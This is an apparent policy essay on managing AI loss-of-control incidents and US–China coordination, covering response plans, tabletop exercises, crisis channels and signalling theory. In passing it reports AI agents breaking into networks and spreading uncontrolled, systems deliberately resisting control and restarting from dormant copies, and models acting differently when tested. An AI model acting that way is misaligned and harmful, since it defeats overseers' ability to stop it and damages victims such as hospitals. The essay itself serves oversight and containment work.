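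Developers should give an agent only the access it needs, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes frequently. They should decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and run drills. They should also open a channel for reports from outsiders. A company that found a stray agent in its network could then report it to the developer, if it could tell whose agent it was.

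A developer that followed this advice would be much better prepared, but the government would still need its own plan. Voluntary guidance can't give an agency the power to suspend a model. Each developer sets its own severity scores, and NIST, NSA and CISA leave common scoring to future work, so two companies could rate the same escape differently. The definition of a control incident also excludes anything an agent was told to do, so it doesn't cover a criminal using a model to attack a hospital.

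Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the NIST guidance leaves victims exposed. One of its ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, but a hospital has no way to make a developer do so.

NIST is aware of some of the gaps. In May 2026, it held a workshop on AI incident management with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the remaining work, including updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

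### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 covers disasters of every kind. It mentions AI security once, in a long list of things for officials to monitor that also includes the weather, forests and animal diseases. AI does not appear among the types of incident or in the list of ministries that lead the response to each type. Zhang and colleagues, like several other researchers, treat the plan as evidence that Beijing ranks AI incidents with earthquakes and epidemics, but the text supports this only weakly.

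An agent breaking into a network would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, which the plan assigns to the cyberspace administration. It is less clear who would lead if an AI system caused a financial market crash without hacking anything.

| Question | American practices | China's national plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The developer | The top leadership in the gravest cases; otherwise local or provincial authorities |
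| How do they judge severity? | Each developer sets its own scores | Four levels for most incidents, with standards set by the central government |
| Who can stop a system? | The developer | Officials may suspend business and production, but the text does not mention AI models |
| How does the public find out? | The developer shares information | First press conference normally within 24 hours |

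Two of the plan's general rules would suit an AI incident well. Officials must immediately report anything that could become a major emergency, whatever its current level, and they should raise the response level decisively for rare, extreme events. The plan also requires regular drills. It encourages international exchanges between emergency teams but does not include a procedure for warning other countries.

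In September 2025, TC260, a Chinese standards committee, released a more specific guide for companies that provide generative AI services. It defines ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four stages of response, from prevention to recovery. The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the guide covers harmful and illegal content but does not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models. The guide's basic systems and lines of communication could still be useful if one of those models escaped.

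Chinese regulators have shown that they can act quickly without a dedicated plan. In early 2026 they restricted the use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in state-owned companies and government offices. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or important data. But regulators were taking a precaution against a known product, and they had more time than they would if an agent were already out of control in a hospital.

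### Plans for losing control

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on the US government, draws on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning because planners in those fields often have to prepare without knowing when a threat will arrive or what form it will take.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different responses to accidents and to AI systems that deliberately resist control. Accidents call for "circuit-breakers", automatic cut-offs that are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Deliberate resistance calls for a planned series of increasingly strong steps. Officials might first isolate a few machines, then shut down networks and data centres, and in the worst case cut the power. They would then have to remove the threat before restoring anything, because dormant copies of the system could start up again.

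Gruetzemacher argues that companies and governments can install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, but that stronger steps need national-security-level authorisation. The scheme's weakness is that officials must know which kind of incident they face. They may not know this in the first hours, and the scheme doesn't cover how to detect an incident and confirm what it is. It also covers only catastrophes, so it would help little with breaches like those of 2026.

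A government could start with a small, reversible step that suits both kinds of incident, such as an agreement that cloud companies will disconnect a suspect agent's servers for a few hours while someone investigates. The disconnection has to happen early, because containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, as Somani and colleagues warn.

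### How a tabletop exercise works

Participants in a tabletop exercise play officials or company staff. A facilitator describes an imagined incident, lets the players decide what to do, and then adds complications, known as injects. Nobody touches a live system. In *HAIWIRE*, an open-source exercise that is among the simplest, players draw a random AI incident and then a series of random injects. A small group may need only about twenty minutes, according to *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024).

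CISA held a larger exercise in June 2024, when more than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, they worked on security incidents involving AI systems and looked for better ways to share information. Seven months later, CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing such information voluntarily.

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" is the exercise closest to the emergencies discussed here. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with different participants. Each exercise in the series lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. The players acted as the US president's senior security advisers, and the facilitator acted as national security adviser.

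In the first of two turns, they faced a huge cyberattack that the government could not trace. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives were responsible and were spreading through computer networks worldwide.

The players wanted very different, incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue agent. Many doubted that the government could respond effectively once agents had spread so far. The players wanted faster analysis of AI systems, but noted that most of the experts work for private companies and that the government would need information from whoever ran the affected networks. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a written plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. They thought the United States had not done the thinking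 such a plan requires.

Four runs of one scenario can't show how a real cabinet would behave, and the scenario made the agents so widespread that pessimistic conclusions were almost inevitable. The finding about blame is more convincing because different groups encountered the same problem. It also strengthens the case for identifying a company's own agent in the first message.

European governments have also tried table-top exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Each country's exercise was separate, so they didn't test whether the three governments could reach one another.

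A joint exercise could test the planned AI incident channel. American and Chinese officials could stay in their own capitals and exchange messages about an invented company and hospital, so neither side would reveal how it defends a real network. Observers would record how long the other side took to acknowledge the first message, whether the translation was correct, and whether the internet addresses in the messages reached someone able to block them. A failure would be embarrassing but useful, and the two governments could keep it private.

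### Exchanging methods for testing models

The United States has put methods for testing models before release on its agenda for talks with China. Developers use three main kinds of test for dangerous abilities:

- questions that measure what a model knows about subjects such as dangerous viruses;
- long practical tasks, such as breaking into a mock network;
- "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with other tools alone.

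Small choices in how a test is run can change the results. A model that fails a hacking task once may succeed if testers allow it fifty attempts or give it better software. If US officials told Chinese officials that an escaped agent had failed an advanced hacking test, the Chinese officials would need to know how many attempts it had before they could judge the danger to their networks.

Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 40 policy documents, which found that American laboratories define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese ones acknowledge the practice but have not adopted it systematically. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

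Chinese institutions do test models, however. In 2025 a government-affiliated institute examined fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often amateurs could get complete attack code from the models, which American testers also want to know. In May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, the national computer emergency team announced an initiative on AI cybersecurity testing, guided by several agencies (*National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026).

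Specialists could share much of their testing method without disclosing what any particular model can do. They could exchange rules for scoring, the number of attempts allowed, the design of uplift studies, and ways to keep an agent inside a test environment. They could also compare ways of checking whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, a problem that Somani and colleagues raise. Each side would withhold its results for unreleased models, details of unfixed weaknesses, and its secret test questions, because a developer could train a model on those questions and make the score meaningless.

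The main objection to exchanging test methods is that it would help a rival. A good hacking test can also be used to train a model to hack, and the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model could make a Chinese system more capable. Better tests might also let a Chinese company release a powerful model sooner, because it would be more confident that the model was safe.

That is a good reason to withhold some tests and techniques, but not all of them. Chinese researchers already use published American methods. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, for example, recommends *WMDP-Bio* and *LAB-Bench*, two public tests of biological knowledge and skills. Sharing a published test gives away almost nothing, although explaining how to run it well gives away a little more. The case for sharing is strongest for methods of containing agents, since a Chinese agent that stays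 in its test environment can't break into an American hospital.

### Cost and preparation time

Karson and Koh count an incident channel among the cheapest tools available to either government. The other measures can be even cheaper, and either country can start two of them alone. The times given in weeks below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Main cost | Preparation time | Needs the other state? |
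|---|---|---|---|
| Response plan | Staff time and agreement between ministries | Months; TC260 took nine from draft to final guide | No |
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours of officials' time, plus the scenario | Weeks | Only if joint |
| Exchange of published test methods | A few specialists and a security review | Weeks after both sides agree to meet | Yes |
| Crisis line | Staff at all hours, translation and equipment | Eight months from the American proposal to opening in 1963 | Yes |

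A RAND-style exercise with 16 players takes 32 person-hours in total, less than one person's working week. Keeping two people on duty around the clock, as at the American end of the Washington–Moscow hotline, would take at least nine full-time staff. Neither is expensive for a government, but ministries find it easier to release people for an afternoon than to keep a desk staffed for decades.

Plans can also be slow because ministries have to agree on who is in charge, and none likes to give up authority. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) recounts that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for incident response to cover AI. The guidance for developers took another fifteen months. A government in a hurry could start with one page that names a lead office, the officials who can approve a suspension and the companies to call. Someone would then have to call the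 numbers every few months to check them, because people change jobs.

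## Which measures change outcomes and which only signal

A cheap measure can be drafted and rehearsed and still have no effect on the outcome of an AI incident. Four questions help separate measures that would change what people know or do from those that would only show concern.

1. Does the measure give someone information they would otherwise lack? A hospital under attack by a foreign company's AI agent already knows that something is wrong. It may not know which internet addresses the agent is using, or whether anyone can stop it.
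2. Does the information arrive in time? An officer watching a missile warning has minutes, while an engineer planning next year's tests can wait for months.
3. Can the receiver act on it? MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recount that the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks of May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.
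4. Would the measure survive a political quarrel? Measures within one country usually would. For those between countries, MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" action, in which each government shares what it chooses without asking for a concession in return. That leaves less for either side to withdraw in a dispute.

A measure that fails one of these may still be useful as a signal of what a government intends. The signal is less informative if a government with other intentions would also send it.

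### When a free message is worth believing

Cheap talk has no direct expense or penalty for its sender, but it can still be useful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability when her employer doesn't. The employer has one demanding job and one easy one. If an able person would be bored in the easy job and a less able person miserable in the demanding one, Sally gains nothing by lying, and the employer can ask her which job suits her. But if the demanding job pays so well that anyone would want it, Sally will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

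A message about an escaped AI agent can contain both kinds of statement. "It was an accident" is like Sally's claim when everyone wants the better job, because a government behind a deliberate attack would also want the victim to believe it. The agent's addresses are different because, after an accident, both governments want the agent stopped, so the sender has no reason to give false ones. An attacker would prefer that the victim not have the real addresses.

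The two sides' interests often overlap only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of this case. The sender knows a value on a scale, and the receiver acts on the sender's report. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the value were somewhat different, so the sender cannot credibly report the exact value, but may be able to report which of a few ranges it falls in. The message can carry more information when the two sides want more similar things.

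Suppose incidents have a severity from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The receiving government sets its alert level to match the severity it expects. The sending government is embarrassed and wants that level to be 10 points below the true severity. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the alert level and the level it wants. Reporting exact figures would not work, because the sender would subtract 10 points, the receiver would learn to add them back, and the sender would then subtract more.

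However, a sender can have reason to be honest when the scale has only two words. If "minor" means below 70 and "serious" means above 70, the receiver sets its alert level at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". A sender whose incident rates 80 wants a level of 70. Saying "serious" produces a level 15 points too high, while saying "minor" produces one 35 points too low, so the sender tells the truth.

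With a bias of 10 points, at most two severity levels would be credible. Five levels would require a bias below 2.5 points, and at 25 points or more, no message about severity would be credible. Rival governments should therefore report severity to each other in two or three broad levels and keep finer scales for domestic use.

Farrell and Rabin also assume that the two sides share a language rich enough for any message to be understood, so a message can fail only if it is disbelieved. Washington and Beijing do not yet meet that condition for AI incidents, since one announced a channel for "SI" incidents and the other for "AI" incidents. Agreed definitions would remove misunderstanding as a reason to ignore a message, though they would not make either government honest.

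### Promises and their price

A declaration is harder to believe than a report of something that has happened, because it concerns what a state will do. Farrell and Rabin suggest checking whether the speaker would want others to believe the promise only if it meant to keep it, and whether it would have a reason to keep the promise once they believed it.

A promise of human control over nuclear launches passes the second check, because no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. It probably fails the first, since a government that had secretly automated part of the process might still make the promise to look responsible. MacCarthy and Schonander add that when Biden and Xi endorsed human control in 2024, neither government's policy depended on the other's. The two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

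A sender can make a promise more credible by accepting a loss for making it or for breaking it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to do this. A leader can "tie hands" by making a public commitment that would be politically damaging at home to break, or "sink costs" by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders who send either signal never bluff, although Fearon notes that the reasoning does not seem to hold in every real case.

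Declarations on military AI barely constrain governments, because voters and legislators rarely learn what a warning system's software does. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, applies Fearon's distinction to international bodies, which can commit their members or signal their intentions. The US–China AI channel has done little of either so far. Setting it up required almost nothing of either government, and neither would suffer much for abandoning it.

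Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost. Instalment costs come due later, like the upkeep of a military base. The sender pays reducible costs now but can recover them by doing what it said it would do. In Quek's experiments, a high cost of any of the four kinds could make a signal more credible, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible.

This weakens the case for using cheap measures to demonstrate good faith. Paying the nine or so people needed to staff a crisis line is an instalment cost, and probably too small to impress a rival. Governments should still pay for them, because somebody has to answer the line. A refundable deposit would be closer to what worked in Quek's experiments. A developer could deposit money for a victim's repairs and get it back once the victim confirmed that the agent had gone. The experiments did not concern AI incidents,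 so the idea would need its own trial.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager, 2010) models crises in which a threatened state has options besides fighting or giving in, such as arming or finding new allies. In these crises, even statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker can change what adversaries believe about each other. Some wars happen in the model because a determined state chooses not to declare its intentions, although declaring them would have prevented the war.

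### How much a message should reduce suspicion

Suppose a rival's AI agent is damaging a country's hospitals. Officials there at first think there is a 40% chance that it is a deliberate attack and a 60% chance that it is an accident. The rival's government then tells them it was an accident.

What the message is worth depends on how often each kind of sender would send it. If *a* is the share of attackers who would send it and *c* is the share of accidents that would lead to it, Bayes' rule gives:

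chance of attack after the message = (0.40 × *a*) ÷ (0.40 × *a* + 0.60 × *c*)

If attackers and innocent governments would always say the same thing, both shares are 1 and the answer is still 40%, so the officials have learned nothing. Now suppose the message must include details that the victim can check and that help stop the agent. If only a quarter of attackers but every innocent government would send such a message, the answer falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.60), or about 14%.

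An attacker has reason to withhold true details because they would end the attack. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Addresses and shutdown times come close to verifiable disclosure, since the victim's technicians can test them quickly. Some attackers might send them anyway because they already have what they wanted or want to protect a second agent. The one-quarter figure is only an illustration, and the result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

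| Attackers who would send the message | Chance of attack if every accident leads to a message | Chance of attack if half of accidents do |
|---|---|---|
| All | 40% | 57% |
| Half | 25% | 40% |
| A quarter | 14% | 25% |
| One in ten | 6% | 12% |

The last column shows why reporting inside each country affects the communication line between them. An innocent government sends no message if the company hasn't noticed what its agent did or hasn't told anyone. The more often that happens, the less a message proves. If attackers always claim the incident was an accident and half of innocent governments say nothing, the claim should make officials more suspicious.

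Poor reporting also makes silence harder to interpret. If every accident led to a message, silence would indicate an attack. But if only half of accidents led to a message, and a quarter of attackers also sent one, a government that put the chance of an attack at 40% should raise it only to 50% after hearing nothing. A government that knows nothing yet should therefore say that it is investigating, so that the other side does not have to interpret its silence.

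A fall in suspicion matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose the country's leaders think that leaving a real attack unanswered would be twice as bad as retaliating for an accident. They will retaliate if they put the chance of an attack above one-third, so a message that lowers their estimate from 40% to 14% would lead them to wait instead. Leaders who thought retaliating for an accident was the worse mistake would have waited even at 40%, so the message would not have changed their decision.

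Messages on a crisis line should be required to start with details the victim can use, and the statement that nobody ordered the attack can follow. The details have to come early, because an attacker loses nothing by revealing addresses it has finished with. The receiving office also needs technicians who can check the details immediately, or the message is no better than a bare denial.

A declaration could help by lowering the initial suspicion. If years of consistent behaviour had brought it down to 20%, the same detailed message would reduce it further, to about 6%. A declaration that the other side doesn't believe would leave the initial suspicion at 40%.

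Attackers could also abuse the line. If they learned to sacrifice a decoy agent and send its details, nearly all of them might use the line. Officials who still assumed that only a quarter would do so would put the chance of an attack at 14% when it was 40%. They would hold back when, by their own standard, they should respond. Exercises should therefore include a team that tries to deceive the other side.

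### The slowest step

California allows a developer 15 days to report an incident when no one is in imminent danger. If the US government then used the military line to Beijing, which takes 48 hours to arrange, the two governments might not speak until 17 days after the company discovered the problem, without anyone breaking the law.

A new line that connected immediately would reduce the 17 days to 15. Keeping the old line but adopting New York's 72-hour deadline would reduce them to five. The line accounts for only two of the 17 days, although its encryption and interpreters make it look like the expensive part of the system. But if the company reported within 24 hours, the call would account for two of the remaining three days, and the line would be the next thing to fix.

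If the company also took 30 days to notice the problem, the total would be 47 days under the current arrangements and still 31 days with a 24-hour deadline and an instant line. Governments should therefore run an exercise to time every step before deciding which to improve.

Delays in a warning chain add up, but the chance that the whole chain works is the product of the chances that each step works. A chain might have four steps: the company notices, it reports, its government passes on the warning, and the receiver acts. If three of these work 90% of the time and one works 30% of the time, the whole chain works about 22% of the time. Making one of the reliable steps perfect raises this only to 24%, while improving the weak step to 90% raises it to 66%. These figures assume that the steps fail independently, but in a political quarrel the two steps that involve the other government would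 probably fail together.

### The measures compared

A measure's value also depends on the kind of emergency. In an accident, a company's system does harm that nobody intended. In a misuse case, criminals or terrorists use a model or steal its weights. In a military crisis, two armed forces are already on alert and AI may have misled one of them. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume each measure has been properly set up.

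| Measure | Answers to the four questions | Accident | Misuse | Military crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification from company to government | New facts that officials can use; often late; survives quarrels between states | High: the company has the logs | Medium: it may not see misuse of a model that others run | Low: covers few military systems |
| Shared incident record | New facts for engineers; too slow for the current incident; a domestic record survives best | High for preventing the next one | Medium: shows how attackers work | Low: armed forces keep failures secret |
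| Technical AI channel between states | New facts that technicians can use within hours; untested in a quarrel | High: both sides want the agent stopped | Medium: useful if either state can locate the attacker | Low: technicians cannot promise restraint |
| Leaders' and military lines | Reveal intentions to people with authority; slow to arrange; often fail in a quarrel | Medium: needed if people have died | Low: rarely need a leader | High, if someone answers |
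| Declaration on military AI | Little new information; in place beforehand; gives nobody a task; the text outlasts trust in it | None | None | Low: may reduce initial suspicion |
| Response plan | No new facts, but saves time and tells receivers what to do; survives quarrels | High: says who can disconnect an agent | High: the first steps are similar | Medium: helps only the civilian side |
| Tabletop exercise | Shows officials what their plans lack while they can still fix it; joint ones may stop in a quarrel | Medium | Medium | Medium: players know the war is not real |
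| Exchange of test methods | Helps specialists to judge a warning; takes months; may stop in a quarrel | Medium: fewer escapes, clearer warnings | Medium: better checks before release | Low |

No single measure passes all four parts of the test in every case. A response plan contains no information about an incident, but whoever receives a warning may be unable to act on it without a plan. Notification produces the facts that are sent over a technical channel. A government that funds only one of these measures can therefore gain very little.

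Rival governments' interests are closest on misuse, because neither wants terrorists to have a biological weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander put weapons and offensive hacking on their short list of subjects for the US–China talks for similar reasons. The channel still rates only medium, because the governments may not know where the criminal is.

Low-cost measures are weakest in a military crisis because there is less time, both sides have more reason to deceive, and the most important communication lines are the most likely to go unanswered.

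### The charge of false comfort

Critics argue that a weak measure can be worse than none, because it lets a leader or a company appear to have dealt with a problem. The best evidence comes from promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks with governments and each other.

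The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase from the original text. A company scored a point for an indicator if it had published enough by the end of 2024 to show that it had done what the phrase described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

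These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. Some signatories also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The scores are best read as showing that outsiders could confirm about half of what the companies had promised. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody set up a way to monitor them, and warn that such pledges can give an illusion of action.

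A good score also did not mean that a company would avoid incidents or report them promptly. About eighteen months after the period the study covered, agents belonging to OpenAI, the top scorer, broke into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal.

Later promises have a similar record. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will handle severe risks. By November 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

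Publishing a safety framework did not show that a company would act on it either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, the commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

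Companies can also change these promises on their own. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, notes that when one company weakens its standards, its competitors have a commercial reason to follow. It also notes that several companies have delayed or restricted models after internal tests, so the promises, or the concern behind them, sometimes affect behaviour.

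The evidence from these studies supports the view that people cannot safely rely on a voluntary promise that no one monitors. A government would make that mistake if it skipped its own preparations because companies had made such promises. None of the studies shows that the promises made anyone less safe, since that would require knowing what companies and governments would have done without the promises.

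A modest agreement could also weaken the political will for a stronger one, since leaders have limited time and the public may be satisfied that they have acted. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the US–China talks to produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander would put off red lines until a long exchange of technical information has built some trust. If the agreements McGuire wants are achievable, settling for an exchange of information could waste the chance to reach them.

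The charge is therefore strongest where a better measure is achievable. A state legislature can require a report in three days as easily as in 15, so passing the weaker rule means accepting slower reporting unnecessarily. Weak rules can also spread, as when New York and Illinois adopted essentially the same narrow definition of an incident as California. For AI in nuclear command, a stronger measure is much harder to achieve. Rivals distrust each other and, as Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, could not verify strict limits, so a declaration probably displaces very little.

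### Whether small measures grow

Defenders of low-cost measures reply that these measures create the habits and offices that stronger ones need. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers support this view. In 2016, the United States was able to use an office set up for nuclear messages to complain about election hacking. Karson and Koh now propose copying the centers for AI.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers broader evidence from fifty older ways of holding powerful people and organisations to account, from referees in sport to the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision, for example, started as an agreement among the banks being supervised, and legislation later made it binding.

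This shows that large systems can start small, but not how often small measures grow. A collection of well-known mechanisms tends to leave out rules that led nowhere, and there may have been many more of those. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against mistaking a start for a solution. They see publishing a company's decisions as a first step, followed by contracts that let an outsider stop a project, and then by law.

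Voluntary measures can last. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the promises companies made in 2023. Those promises may have survived, and had only a modest effect, because they required little. California's reporting law is a somewhat better example, since OpenAI, which once opposed it, now wants the state to strengthen it. Amending that law is easier than starting from nothing because the office and reporting form already exist.

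Whether a measure grows may depend partly on how easily people can see it failing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies say exactly what they will do and what evidence would prove they have done it, and suggest a public progress report after six months. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has tested that power, they would rather the organisation say so than describe its procedures.

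Governments could apply the same standard to the US–China AI channel without revealing secrets. They could name the two offices, give an opening date, and publish how many minutes each side took to acknowledge the last test message. If a reply was slow or never came, legislators and officials would know the channel needed repair before they had to depend on it.
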